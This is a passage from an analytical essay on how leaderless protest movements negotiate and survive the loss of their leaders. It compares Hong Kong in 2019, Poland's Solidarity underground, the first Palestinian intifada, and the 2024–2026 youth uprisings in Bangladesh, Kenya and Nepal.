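Francis Lee and his colleagues surveyed protesters throughout the movement. The Centre for Communication and Public Opinion Survey's *Research Report on Public Opinion during the Anti-Extradition Bill* (2020) covers 26 surveys of 17,233 respondents between June and December 2019. *Hong Kong's Summer of Uprising* uses 19 surveys from the same project, with 12,231 respondents up to the end of August, so their results are not independent. At most marches, interviewers approached every tenth person.

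| Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Radical tactics are understandable when the government fails to listen | 69 per cent agreed on 16 June, and 92 to 98 per cent from late July |
| The radical protesters are speaking out on my behalf | 94 to 98 per cent agreed, July to December |
| I have stood on the front lines to impede the police | 3 to 20 per cent, August to December |
| If the government only suspends the bill, the movement should pause | At most 5 per cent agreed, June to August |
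| Leaderless protests are more effective than protests with leaders | 73 per cent agreed, mid-June to late July |

The 2019 protesters tolerated radical tactics even though most of them did not use them. Disagreement over such tactics had split the movement in 2014. In 2019 protesters still disagreed about what to do next, but they kept working together. Roughly half usually wanted to escalate, and most of the others wanted to continue as before.

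The surveys cannot show how much individuals changed their minds. Lee and colleagues point out that moderate protesters may have stopped coming, which would raise the share of radicals even if nobody became more radical. Between 73 and 80 per cent of respondents in August said that mass arrests made them more motivated to protest, but the surveys missed people whom the arrests had frightened away.

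People who used LIHKG more often were more favourable to radical action in all eight surveys that Lee and colleagues tested, even after adjusting for age, political views and use of other media. The forum may have persuaded them, or it may have attracted people who already held such views.

The wider public was more divided, though still sympathetic. In a telephone survey of 2,008 residents in November and December, 62 per cent supported the movement and 18 per cent opposed it. A police complaints body commissioned the survey, and that body is unlikely to have pushed for a result favourable to the protesters.

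### New tactics, but no way to settle

A movement adapts tactically when it finds new ways to press for the same aims, and strategically when it changes its aims, their priority or the terms on which it would stop. Tufekci's "tactical freeze" covers failures of both kinds, but Hong Kong's protesters were good at tactical adaptation and poor at strategic adaptation.

The 2019 protesters changed tactics often. Within three months they had used marches, strikes, airport sit-ins, a human chain across the city, singing in shopping malls and boycotts of businesses that supported the government. They could also correct mistakes. After a crowd at the airport detained two men from the mainland in August, protesters apologised online and at the airport the next day.

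The movement avoided fixed sites so that the police could not surround protesters and arrest them in large numbers, but protesters did not always follow this tactic. In November 2019 they fortified themselves inside the Polytechnic University, and the police surrounded it. Siu, Lum and colleagues reported that about 1,000 people had left through police checkpoints within days. The police took the details of roughly 300 who were under 18 and arrested the others.

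The protesters managed one important strategic change in the first weeks. Many had called for Lam to resign, but the final list of demands replaced this with democratic elections. Lee and colleagues describe an implicit consensus that the priorities should be an investigation into the police and universal suffrage. The five demands were:

- the complete withdrawal of the extradition bill
- an independent inquiry into the conduct of the police
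- an end to official descriptions of the protests as riots
- the release of arrested protesters and the dropping of charges
- free elections for the chief executive and the whole legislature

The slogan "five demands, not one less" then made it difficult to propose accepting fewer.

On 4 September Lam announced that she would withdraw the bill. She also offered two new members for the existing police complaints body and a series of public dialogues, but no independent inquiry. At the first dialogue she faced 150 residents the government had chosen by lot. They could criticise her, but none could tell her which further concession would end the protests.

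An independent inquiry was the most plausible basis for a compromise. About 80 per cent of the public supported one in September, as did many business leaders, and it would have been a smaller concession for Beijing than free elections. Some protesters might have stopped in return for an inquiry, but they could not find out how many others would do the same, and nobody could promise the government that the clashes would end. Lai and Sing (2020), in *Solidarity and Implications of a Leaderless Movement in Hong Kong*, count this lack of legitimate representatives for talks among the movement's main risks.

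However, the refusal to stop in September was not necessarily a failure to decide. In a poll just after Lam's announcement, about 76 per cent of the public thought that withdrawing the bill was not enough. A committee with full powers to negotiate might also have turned her down.

A smaller episode is better evidence of the movement's difficulty with agreements. In November protesters at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had blocked the Tolo Highway, a main road beside the campus. At 3 a.m. on 15 November masked protesters announced they would open one lane in each direction as a goodwill gesture. They gave the government 24 hours to guarantee that local elections would take place on 24 November, and threatened to close the road again if it refused. A few hours later the student union said it had not known about the election demand, the South China Morning Post reported.

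Traffic was moving by midday. The South China Morning Post reported that obstacles thrown from a bridge blocked the road again that night, before the deadline but after most of the protesters had left the campus. It is unclear from the report who threw them or why. An official deciding whether to accept the masked protesters' terms would not have known whether the people making the offer controlled the bridge.

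The 2019 movement could not reliably restrain violence. LIHKG users discussed what level of force was acceptable, but Lee and colleagues observe that nothing made front-line protesters follow these norms, and their behaviour moved further from them over time. On 11 November a man set fire to a 57-year-old who had been arguing with protesters. Two days later a brick killed a 70-year-old cleaner during a clash between protesters and residents. The norm against condemning fellow protesters had prevented a split, but it also discouraged moderates from trying to stop such attacks.

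Rowena He, a historian at the Chinese University, saw a related problem during the campus standoff. In *To Lead or Not to Lead* (He, 2020), she argued that the ban on a "main stage" discouraged experienced people from contributing, and that in practice radicals who did not necessarily speak for the majority then made uncompromising decisions. Her argument is close to Freeman's about hidden leadership, but it is based on only one campus under very unusual conditions.

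Early in the movement, the political scientist Jonathan Pinckney had predicted some of these problems. In a South China Morning Post article, *Can Hong Kong’s extradition protesters succeed without a leader?*, he wrote that leaderless movements unite easily around a simple goal but find planning and compromise harder. His prediction that such movements would tend to remain peaceful was less accurate.

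### The district council election

On 24 November 2019, less than two weeks after some of the worst violence, about 71 per cent of registered voters voted in the district council elections. Pro-democracy candidates won nearly 390 of the 452 elected seats with about 57 per cent of the vote. The voting system exaggerated their lead, but it was still a clear victory.

The election had a register of voters, a fixed date and a rule for deciding who had won, all of which the forum lacked. Pro-democracy parties and local activists had also agreed not to compete with each other in most districts, which Egypt's two reformist candidates had failed to do. A leaderless movement could therefore win an election when organisations supplied the candidates and the state supplied the procedure. Taking part in the election was a strategic change for the people who stood and campaigned, although the movement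 as a whole never agreed to move from the streets to elections.

The councils mostly dealt with local matters and had no power to grant the remaining demands. Their new members were known people with a mandate, but nobody had authorised them to negotiate for the protesters. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that hundreds of people gathered near the Polytechnic University the day after the vote to demand the release of the protesters still inside, and that election winners went there too. Some protesters told the South China Morning Post that they were pleased with the result but would keep coming out.

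### The security law and the opposition by 2026

The protests shrank in early 2020 as Covid-19 spread and the government restricted gatherings. On 30 June Beijing imposed a national security law without consulting Hong Kong's legislature. The law set penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. The first trial under it ended in a conviction in 2021. The judges found that the movement's slogan "Liberate Hong Kong, revolution of our times" could incite secession, so chanting it could put any protester at legal risk, not only a leader.

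The opposition's most ambitious attempt at strategic planning was an unofficial primary in July 2020, in which more than 600,000 people voted to choose candidates for the legislature. Benny Tai, who helped organise it, hoped the opposition would win a majority, block the budget and force the chief executive to respond to the five demands. The government postponed the election. The primary had given the opposition a way to make decisions, but it had also identified organisers and candidates to the police, who arrested more than 50 of them in January 2021. In November 2024 a court sentenced 45 people to prison, for terms ranging from just over four years to ten years for Tai.

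In 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules so that officials could reject any candidate they considered unpatriotic. Most of the pro-democracy district councillors resigned or lost their seats that year, and in 2023 the government cut the directly elected council seats to 88. The Civil Human Rights Front disbanded in August 2021. The League of Social Democrats, one of the last parties to hold street protests, disbanded in June 2025. Members of the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve it that December. That month a court also convicted Jimmy Lai, whose newspaper had supported the protests, of national security offences. By the start of 2026 no major opposition party was operating openly in the city, and many of the best-known activists were in prison or abroad.

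The government never reintroduced the extradition bill. But the security law allows mainland authorities to take over certain cases and try the suspects in mainland courts, which is much of what the protesters had feared from the bill.

### Whether Beijing would have yielded to anyone

Beijing may have been unwilling to allow free elections in Hong Kong no matter how the protesters organised themselves. Reuters reported in August 2019 that Lam had sent Beijing an assessment of the five demands and suggested withdrawing the bill, but that Beijing had told her not to concede any of the demands. It evidently relented on the bill a few weeks later, but not on elections.

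Lam had little authority to make a deal herself. In a leaked recording of a private meeting, she told business leaders that she served two masters, Beijing and the people of Hong Kong, and had little room to offer a political solution. *The Hong Kong Government is as Leaderless as the Protesters* (Manuel, 2019) attributes the difficulty of bargaining to both a distant Beijing and a shifting protest movement. Even if the protesters had elected a negotiating team, Lam could not have promised what they wanted.

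Two earlier movements in the city help separate the effects of leadership from the effects of what protesters demanded. In 2003 an organised march of half a million people led the government to shelve a national security bill. In 2012 a campaign with well-known student leaders persuaded the government to drop a plan for compulsory patriotic education.

| Demand | Movements with recognised leaders or organisers | The 2019 movement |
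|---|---|---|
| Drop an unpopular proposal | Succeeded in 2003 and 2012 | Succeeded: the government withdrew the extradition bill |
| Allow free elections | Failed in 2014 | Failed |

In these cases, the results depended on what the movement demanded rather than on whether it had leaders. Four movements are too few to rule out an effect of structure, but they undermine the claim that the 2019 protesters won more than those of 2014 because they were leaderless. The 2019 protesters also had more public support and faced a business elite less united behind the government.

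The comparison is also a limited test of survival because the police responded differently. In 2014 they mostly waited for the occupation to lose support, but in 2019 they arrested nearly 2,400 people within four months. The 2019 protests show that a leaderless movement can withstand mass arrests for months, but they don't show that the 2014 students' movement would have collapsed under the same treatment. Earlier government repression had also helped make the 2019 movement leaderless.

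The evidence about agreements is more direct. In 2014 known representatives could meet officials and hear their terms, but failed to organise a vote on how to respond. In 2019 even a promise to keep two lanes of a highway open for a day did not hold. A fairer test of what leaders add would have required an offer that Beijing was prepared to honour, such as an independent inquiry into the police, but neither movement received one.

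## Case histories of movements that lost leaders and still negotiated

Poland's Solidarity union and the first Palestinian intifada, two movements of the 1980s, lost leaders to prison or exile, yet both led to signed agreements. Neither was leaderless. Each left many decisions to local groups but kept a central body and a way of replacing that body's members. The two cases therefore test whether a movement with leaders can survive losing them and still negotiate.

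### Poland after the arrests of December 1981

Solidarity grew out of a strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk in August 1980 and became the first independent trade union in the Eastern bloc. By September 1981 it had about 10 million members. Their delegates elected a National Commission, with Lech Wałęsa, the electrician who had led the strike, as chairman. The Commission finished a meeting in Gdańsk around midnight on 12 December, and most of its members went back to their hotels, which the police then surrounded. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led the government and the Communist party, declared martial law. The authorities interned thousands of people, including Wałęsa and almost everyone who had attended the meeting.

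*Konspira* (Lopinski, Moskit and Wilk, 1990) contains interviews with seven leaders of Solidarity's underground. Zbigniew Bujak, who headed the Warsaw region, escaped arrest because he was waiting for a train. He recalled that the wives of security officers had warned the union about internment camps a year earlier, but said it had never occurred to him that the government could impose martial law. Solidarity was unprepared to lose its leaders, but it had branches in workplaces across the country and regional officers whom members knew.

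The survivors took four months to agree on a national leadership. Early in 1982 Eugeniusz Szumiejko, who had belonged to the National Commission's presidium, helped set up a body called OKO. Its founders feared that the government might persuade some activists to negotiate in Solidarity's name while the others were locked up. Nearly a hundred people came to work for OKO, but it lacked the best-known leaders. Bujak was indignant that people he did not know claimed to act for the whole union.

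In April, Bujak and the leaders of three other regions founded the Temporary Coordinating Commission, known by its Polish initials, TKK. Szumiejko could have kept OKO as a rival, but he joined the TKK because he thought the union needed a single organisation. OKO already had a staff and a printing operation, so the TKK's main advantage was that people recognised the names on its statements.

Olaszek's *Program podziemnej Solidarności*, a history of the underground's programme, says the TKK's founders called it a temporary commission to show that they still recognised Wałęsa and the National Commission elected in 1981. If the police arrested a TKK member, someone else from the same region took the seat. The Wrocław region lost three leaders in a row to arrest between 1982 and 1984. Bujak told Lopinski and colleagues that regional committees also had two or three substitute leaderships ready,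 and he could name his likely successors.

Bujak had at first opposed any national body because he thought its main effect would be to let the police arrest more people at once. The TKK's founders settled on a federation, in which the commission set the general direction and the regions ran their own affairs. There was no national distribution network whose records could lead the police from one city to the next.

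Regional leaders organised the factories similarly. In Wrocław, couriers delivered newspapers through one channel, while the leaders consulted factory representatives through another. Factory groups collected dues, helped the families of arrested workers and printed newsletters. In April 1982 the police almost completely destroyed the group at the Pafawag factory, probably with an informer's help, but groups in other factories carried on.

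The police also kept catching people who delivered *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, the main underground weekly in Warsaw. Its publishers responded by printing fewer copies themselves and giving local groups stencils to make their own. This decentralised distribution, but readers everywhere still got the same text, including the TKK's statements.

### Disputes over strategy

The underground's leaders disagreed about what their organising was for. In March 1982 the interned activist Jacek Kuroń argued for a general strike and did not rule out force. Bujak and his deputy Wiktor Kulerski wanted to build an "underground society" of independent newspapers, classes and aid committees that could last for years. Władysław Frasyniuk, who led the Wrocław region, thought their plan worthy but close to surrender, because he believed only workers in large factories could make the government give way.

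In July the TKK named its conditions for talks, including legal status for the union, an end to repression and an amnesty. The government made no concessions. On 31 August about 118,000 people demonstrated, according to the interior ministry. Parliament banned the union in October, and the TKK called a four-hour national strike for 10 November. The ministry counted strikes in only 28 workplaces. The ministry had a reason to undercount, but Olaszek also regards the day as a defeat for the union.

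Having recognised leaders did not guarantee the TKK good timing. Olaszek concludes that they opposed a general strike when people were most willing to join one and called for it after that willingness had faded. Bogdan Borusewicz, one of the Gdańsk leaders, admitted in 1984 that the commission had never chosen firmly between a long campaign and a general strike.

It did let the movement change course after a failure. The TKK cancelled protests planned for December and later organised boycotts of the 1984 and 1985 elections, which people could join at little risk.

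Some activists rejected the TKK's aims as well as its tactics. According to Przystanek Historia's *Koncepcje oporu społecznego w okresie stanu wojennego 1981–1983*, Kornel Morawiecki's group Fighting Solidarity openly sought to remove the Communists from power, whereas the union wanted to regain the position it had held before martial law. Because Morawiecki had set up his own organisation, his refusal to compromise did not bind the union.

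### From the amnesty to the Round Table

The police caught Bujak in May 1986, after he had spent more than four years in hiding. An amnesty that summer freed almost all political prisoners. Wałęsa, whom the government had released in November 1982, then appointed an open council of seven former underground leaders.

This left the union with two leaderships, and its arrangements for replacing prisoners did not cover what would happen when they were released. The people who had replaced the arrested leaders on the TKK wanted to stay underground and protect their helpers and equipment, while the released leaders wanted to work openly. Wałęsa ended the division in 1987 by creating a single executive.

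In the spring of 1988 a new generation of workers went on strike, with legalising the union as their main demand. The shipyard workers in Gdańsk returned to work without an agreement. A second wave of strikes began in August, and General Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister, met Wałęsa and agreed to negotiations that would cover the union's status. Wałęsa then persuaded the young strikers, with difficulty, to suspend their action. In 2011, Wael Ghonim was unable to secure a similar suspension of protests for Egyptian officials.

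The Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989. The government legalised Solidarity, which agreed to take part in an early election that reserved 65 per cent of lower-house seats for the Communist party and its allies. Voters would choose the new Senate freely. In June Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 Senate seats.

The talks had assumed that Jaruzelski would become president. Solidarity could have abandoned the bargain after this landslide, but some of its legislators helped him win narrowly in July by staying away or spoiling their ballots. The Communists' smaller allies then joined Solidarity, and its candidate, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became prime minister. Solidarity gained much more from the settlement than either side had expected in April.

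### Why Wałęsa could still commit people

Wałęsa's authority came from his election in 1981, and the underground's main leaders never tried to transfer it to anyone else. OKO consulted him on some of its statements while he was interned, and the TKK met him secretly in April 1983. Bogdan Lis, another founder of the TKK, said the government had looked for former leaders willing to run a tame version of Solidarity but found none. The government therefore had no credible alternative to Wałęsa as a negotiating partner.

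The union's name had also come to represent a specific demand, its legalisation. Workers too young to have played much part in the original Solidarity could strike for that without first agreeing on a new programme. When Wałęsa asked them to go back to work, he could point to talks about legalisation, which was easier than persuading them to accept a compromise they had never discussed.

His authority had limits. Fighting Solidarity opposed the Round Table, and some members of the National Commission elected in 1981 objected that he had bypassed them. He had no power to order strikers back to work, and they might have refused to go. The election later gave voters a chance to show that they accepted his course.

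Solidarity's organisation ensured that there was still somebody to negotiate with when the government became willing, but it does not explain why the talks began when they did. The TKK had sought talks in July 1982, and Olaszek notes that its demands for legalisation and an end to repression stayed the same throughout. Meanwhile, the economy failed to recover and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow.

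### How the Palestinian leadership replaced its members

Israel had occupied the West Bank and the Gaza Strip since 1967. The main leaders of the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), a coalition of nationalist factions, were in exile in Tunis. An earlier leadership inside the territories, the National Guidance Committee, had been made up of mayors and other prominent people who worked openly. Israel banned it and jailed or deported many of its members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Coalition Coordinates Palestinian Unrest*.

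In December 1987 a road accident in Gaza set off protests that grew into the intifada, Arabic for "shaking off". Within weeks, activists from Fatah, the Popular Front, the Democratic Front and the Communists had formed the Unified National Leadership of the Uprising (UNLU). According to *The Organisation of Resistance*, a chapter in *Living the Intifada*, as many as 15 people attended the first meetings, but the four factions soon agreed to send one delegate each, whatever their size.

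The delegates were anonymous. Factions tended to choose able younger members whom the Israeli security services did not yet know. Each delegate took the faction's views to the UNLU and explained the UNLU's decisions to the faction. When Israel arrested a delegate, the faction sent another, who took over the seat and the network behind it without having to win a personal following.

The UNLU gave instructions in numbered leaflets, roughly one every two weeks. The leaflets announced strike days and shop hours, and asked lawyers to reduce their fees and students to study for their exams. In March 1988 Israel's police minister said the police had arrested the people responsible for leaflet 11. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most of Arab Instigators in Custody, Israelis Report*, Palestinian sources said these were minor figures who only distributed leaflets. Leaflet 12 still appeared. But people did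 not follow every instruction, and JTA's *IDF Arrests Underground Members as Two More Die in West Bank* reported that a general strike called in leaflet 11 had not taken place.

The UNLU numbered its leaflets, but anyone with a printing press could issue one in its name. Two versions of leaflet 10 circulated in March 1988. The Popular Front's version told West Bank members of Jordan's parliament to resign, a demand the other factions thought premature and left out of theirs. In May the Popular Front issued its own leaflet 17, calling for total civil disobedience. In Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, the generals could have exposed such a conflict by checking signatures, but a leaflet's number did not prove who had written it.

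Local committees did much of the practical work. They stored medicine, taught children whose schools Israel had closed, delivered food to places under curfew and watched for soldiers. They were strongest where political groups and community associations had already been active. *The Organisation of Resistance* compares the whole network to a bunch of grapes, in which cutting one stem affects only the grapes attached to it. The uprising also continued after Israeli commandos killed Khalil al-Wazir, the PLO leader responsible for the territories, in Tunis in April 1988.

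Some of the unity depended on force. A shopkeeper who ignored a strike risked a firebomb, and an attacker stabbed the mayor of El Bireh during the campaign to make officials appointed by Israel resign. Most Palestinian police officers working for Israel resigned, which shows the UNLU's power but not how many of them agreed with it. MERIP's *Eyeless in Judea* (1990) adds that activists compelled hundreds of informers and collaborators to recant. This made the underground harder to infiltrate, so the coercion also helped the movement survive.

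### Pearlman's argument about cohesion

In *Violence, Nonviolence and the Palestinian National Movement*, the political scientist Wendy Pearlman (2012) argues that a movement needs cohesion to sustain large-scale nonviolent protest, because people must be able to act together and hold back when soldiers attack them. She judges cohesion by whether members accept the leadership, have institutions for making joint decisions, and broadly agree on goals. In a divided movement, nobody can enforce restraint, and factions may use violence to compete with one another. She does not claim that cohesion is enough, since a united movement can also choose violence.

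The first intifada fits this pattern. A count by the Palestinian Centre for the Study of Nonviolence found that 95 per cent of the actions requested in the first 17 leaflets were nonviolent, though it did not measure what people did. Hamas, an Islamist group founded during the uprising, was not part of the Unified National Leadership of the Uprising. Pearlman's interviews suggested that Hamas nevertheless held back because it would have lost support if it had departed too far from the public consensus.

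Pearlman contrasts this with the second intifada, which began in 2000 and was much bloodier. No single leadership decided its goals or methods. At least half a dozen ceasefires collapsed or never took effect, which she attributes largely to the lack of a leadership strong enough to enforce them. During the same years, some villages kept up nonviolent protests against Israel's separation barrier for long periods. Organisers told her that the local factions there had agreed on a single committee that people trusted. Comparing these villages with others in the same period avoids the differences between the 1980s and the 2000s, but the villages that managed to agree may also have differed from the others in other ways.

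Repression may also cause both division and violence. In *Occupation and the First Intifada, 1967–1993*, Pearlman (2011) says that long rebellion and repression increased both in the first intifada's later years. *Against the engine of violence*, The Electronic Intifada's review of her book, found its focus on internal politics narrow at times, but noted that she gave more weight to an opponent's refusal of the movement's demands. Cohesion could still matter under those conditions, but comparing the two intifadas cannot show how much.

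### How the exiled PLO took over

By 1990 Israel had arrested many of the UNLU's experienced members. After a large round of arrests that March, more prominent Palestinians with closer ties to the PLO took over what remained of it. The factions could fill vacant positions faster than they could replace several years of experience.

The UNLU also lost control over violence. It first offered collaborators an amnesty and later called for their punishment. In 1990 it asked activists to give suspected collaborators time to repent, but too few armed activists obeyed, and the killings continued.

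At first the PLO's leaders in Tunis could not make the UNLU follow their instructions, but they gradually took a larger part in writing its leaflets. The UNLU partly accepted this because it wanted Israel to recognise the PLO as the Palestinians' representative. The UNLU's delegates could run a strike anonymously, but to negotiate they would have had to give up the secrecy that protected them.

Formal talks began in Madrid in 1991. Israel would not deal openly with the PLO, so leaders from the territories attended as part of a joint delegation with Jordan and took guidance from the PLO leadership in Tunis. In 1993, PLO officials outside the delegation reached an agreement with Israel in secret talks in Norway, without the knowledge of most of the delegation. Israel and the PLO recognised each other, and Palestinians gained limited self-rule, but the agreement left borders, Jerusalem, settlements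 and refugees for later.

The PLO signed for the Palestinians but could not make every armed group comply. Hamas rejected the agreement and attacked Israelis, while Israel continued to expand its settlements. Pearlman says that many of the civic groups behind the first intifada gave way to the new Palestinian Authority, which had weak institutions and thirteen security forces under Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader. The Palestinians had won recognition and limited self-government, but the final talks failed in 2000 without producing a state.

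### Features the two movements shared

Five features helped these movements keep some strategic capacity after losing leaders:

- Organisation built before the blow. Solidarity had sixteen months of legal existence and branches in workplaces where members met every day. Arouri, in *From the streets to the committees, Palestine is united*, a memoir by a former UNLU member, traces the intifada to the unions and committees that Palestinians built in the 1970s and 1980s.
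- Rules of succession. A seat belonged to a region in Poland and to a faction in the UNLU, so each group knew who had to fill it. The Poles adopted their rule only after the mass arrests.
- An authenticated voice. Known leaders signed the TKK's statements, which gave people a better reason to trust them than a number on a leaflet.
- Local autonomy. Factories and villages could keep working without fresh orders and adapt to local conditions.
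- A recognised body able to bargain. Wałęsa and the PLO could meet the opponent while other people ran the resistance in secret.

A movement can have one of the last two features without the other if its negotiators lose touch with the people who must keep an agreement. In Poland, Bujak, Frasyniuk and Lis went from the underground to the Round Table, but the Palestinians who had led the uprising had little part in the secret talks in Norway. This may help explain why Solidarity's agreement held better, though the opponents and the issues were also very different.

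The forty villages in the valley could copy most of these arrangements. Each village would have one seat on a council and name two substitutes. The council would agree in advance how to verify its messages and how many votes it needed to accept a truce. None of this requires a commander, although the nine dissenting villages would still have to respect the result.

### Help from outside and the choice of cases

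Both movements had outside help, which can keep a movement alive while changing who makes its decisions. Lis said the Gdańsk underground received half its operating funds from the West, counting printing and radio equipment. The Catholic Church sheltered opposition activities, although the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Church favoured disbanding the underground's national structure. In the Palestinian territories, other factions accused Fatah of using its control of money to push them aside.

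The opponents also left many leaders alive. Poland's government released Wałęsa after eleven months and freed most of the others by 1986. An opponent that killed every leader it caught would have tested the rules of succession much more severely. Neither government began serious negotiations just because the movement was ready. The Israeli government that signed the 1993 agreement had come to power through an election only the year before.

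These cases are well known partly because the movements lasted, so their shared features may be less reliable than they look. A Warsaw committee linking 63 workplaces had many of the same strengths as the TKK. It published two journals and freed a wounded activist from a hospital, but by the end of August 1982 the police had arrested almost all its members.

The failure of WiN, an anti-Communist underground formed in Poland in 1945, had taught Lis to distrust central command. WiN replaced its national leadership each time the police destroyed it. After breaking up the fourth leadership, the police set up a fifth themselves and used it to deceive Western intelligence services for several years. Because of its succession rule, WiN continued in name under police control. To learn how much the five features help, researchers would have to identify all the movements that had them before a crackdown,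 including those like WiN, and count how many could still make an agreement afterwards.

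## Case histories from 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, young protesters who organised largely online drove out leaders in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar, made Kenya's president withdraw a tax bill, and defeated Serbia's ruling party in an election. None of the five movements had a single leader, but they differed in whether anyone could speak for the protesters once the government gave way. The five cases are therefore a rough test of Chenoweth and Cebul's view that lasting gains depend on turning protest into electoral and institutional influence.

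### Bangladesh: coordinators who could name a government

In June 2024 a court in Bangladesh restored a rule that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of people who had fought for independence in 1971. Students who opposed it formed Students Against Discrimination. Instead of electing a president, the group published the names of "coordinators" from many universities, none of whom could command the others.

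In late July the police detained six of the best-known coordinators, who then called off the protests in a video. Coordinators who were still free said the police had forced the six to make the statement, and the protests went on. It helped that these coordinators had the same rank as the six and could contradict them. Signed messages, which solve Lamport's problem of lying generals, would not have helped, because the statement really did come from the six.

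On 3 August the coordinators replaced nine demands with one, the resignation of Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. She fled by helicopter two days later as huge crowds approached her residence. *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026) cites an estimate that the state had killed 1,400 people by then.

Bangladesh's army chief announced that an interim government would take over. Within a day the student coordinators rejected military rule and proposed Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They met the president and the heads of the armed forces on 6 August 2024, and Yunus took office on 8 August with two coordinators in his cabinet. In Egypt in 2011, nobody in Tahrir Square could propose a leader on the crowd's behalf, and the generals took power themselves.

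The students did much worse at the polls. Nahid Islam, one of the two coordinators in the cabinet, resigned in February 2025 to lead the new National Citizen Party. Dhar reported that in the February 2026 election the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won a two-thirds majority, an Islamist party became the main opposition, and the students' party finished as a minor party. The BNP dates from 1978 and had branches across the country. Bangladesh elects most of its parliament from single-member constituencies, so a new party needs a strong local candidate in each place it hopes to win. The students' party had also entered the election as a junior ally of the Islamists, and some of its best-known members left because of the alliance.

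The movement still made some gains. Hasina was out of power, and voters approved a package of constitutional reforms on election day. But carrying out the reforms now depended on a parliament that the BNP controlled.

### Kenya: a movement with nobody to buy off

In June 2024, protests spread across Kenya against a finance bill that proposed steep new taxes to help the government manage its debt. The protesters chose not to put forward any representatives. The organisers Ndung'u and Wanjiru write in the Journal of Democracy that people debated strategy in live audio rooms on X, used WhatsApp and Telegram to change routes as the police moved, and explained the bill on TikTok and Instagram. Donations went to mobile-money accounts run by trusted organisers, who paid hospital bills and bail and supported bereaved families.

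The organisers avoided having a public leader so that the government could not buy one off. They also called the movement tribeless and partyless to make it harder to set ethnic groups against one another. They insisted that community groups had spent years organising and teaching people about politics before the uprising, which only looked sudden.

Protesters stormed Kenya's parliament on 25 June 2024, and President William Ruto withdrew the finance bill the next day. He then invited young people to talks, but nobody could accept on behalf of the movement. In July he bargained with the veteran opposition leader Raila Odinga instead and brought Odinga's allies into his cabinet. One of them, John Mbadi, became finance minister and steered a new finance bill through parliament in 2025.

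Kenya passes a finance bill every year, so the passage of the 2025 bill does not by itself mean that the protesters lost what they had won. It matters more that parliament revived several of the rejected bill's measures in December 2024, though Dhar goes too far in writing that the old bill had returned "clause by clause" in quieter legislation. Ndung'u and Wanjiru admit that the debt behind the bill never went away, and recall that the slogan "Reject the Finance Bill" grew within days into "Ruto Must Go" and "Reject the IMF". Ruto could grant the original demand in one day, whereas ending Kenya's dependence on its lenders would take years and a detailed plan.

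Sharing leadership did not protect the people who led. The organisers say the state abducted prominent activists and flooded the platforms with misinformation and fake protest routes. Protesters responded by relying on organisers who had earned credibility over years. This helped people tell real messages from false ones, but it also made those organisers hard to replace, so even a movement with no public leader can suffer badly from losing a few people.

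The activist Shakira Wafula told K24 Digital that she thought the movement's dispersion was its strength, since the cause would survive if the government silenced or won over any one voice. But she acknowledged that activists in different parts of the country often worked separately, without combining their efforts. Ruto was still president in July 2026. The general election due in August 2027 will be the first test of whether the movement can turn protest into votes for parliament and the presidency.

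### Nepal: choosing a prime minister on Discord

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked most major social media platforms, and protests against the ban and against corruption began in Kathmandu on 8 September. Police killed 19 people that day. Within a week the protesters had helped to choose a prime minister, in roughly these steps:

1. On 9 September, as crowds set fire to parliament and other buildings, Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Soldiers took control of the streets that night. The army chief, General Ashok Raj Sigdel, began meeting young protesters, and the army asked them to suggest an interim leader.
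2. On 10 September thousands of people debated names on Discord, a chat app popular with video gamers. They used a server called Youth Against Corruption, which had well over 100,000 members. Hami Nepal, a volunteer group known for disaster relief, ran it. About 10,000 people could join the live discussion, and others followed it on YouTube. Participants questioned the organisers and tried to contact possible candidates while the debate went on.
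3. The moderators put a shortlist to a vote. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for fighting corruption, won 3,833 of 7,713 votes.
4. Representatives took her name to army headquarters. Some protesters preferred Kulman Ghising, the former head of the state electricity company, and rival groups scuffled outside. Balendra Shah, the popular mayor of Kathmandu, endorsed Karki.
5. Karki and the protesters' representatives negotiated with Sigdel and President Ram Chandra Paudel, mainly over whether to dissolve parliament. On 12 September Paudel appointed her, dissolved parliament on her advice and set an election for 5 March 2026.

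The online vote was a poor measure of what young Nepalis wanted. Anyone with a link could join from any country, and nobody checked voters' ages, nationality or number of accounts. If the server had 130,000 members, only about 6 per cent voted. Karki received 3,833 votes, so one person with more accounts than that could have outvoted all her supporters. Unelected moderators also decided which names to include.

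The protesters on the server still gave the authorities an answer in time, which the crowd in Gezi Park could not do. Their task was much easier because they had to agree on one person for a six-month job, while the Gezi crowd had to decide whether to accept a government's terms. It also helped that the army wanted an answer and that Karki was acceptable to people who had never heard of the server. Her legal authority came from the president rather than the server, and lawyers questioned it because Nepal's constitution expects a prime minister to come from parliament.

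By January 2026 many protesters were disappointed. Novinite, citing the Associated Press, reported 76 deaths and more than 2,300 injuries in the uprising. A 22-year-old who had lost a leg said he regretted taking part, because the new government had neither ended corruption nor punished those who shot at demonstrators. Several people claimed to speak for Generation Z, but no organisation represented it. Protesters had chosen a nominee in a vote on Discord without agreeing on a programme. Some activists wanted to elect the prime minister directly, others wanted to scrap the constitution, and some opposed holding the March election at all.

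The election nevertheless took place on 5 March. The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), an anti-corruption party founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats. Shah, a former rapper who had joined the party and become its candidate for prime minister, took office on 27 March, according to Outlook India's *'May We All Prosper'*. More than 90% of the members of parliament were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Nepal’s ex-rapper prime minister asks India for cash*.

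In August 2026, Niraula and Sharma judged in *Gen Z‑led uprisings across Asia* that Nepal was so far the only country in the region where young people's anger had led to a transfer of governing power. A month earlier, Dhar had listed Nepal among the countries where someone other than the protesters gained power. Both descriptions fit. The old parties lost power to a party that existed before the uprising and did not answer to the people on the Discord server. The complaints from January were about the earlier caretaker government, whose main duty was to organise the election.

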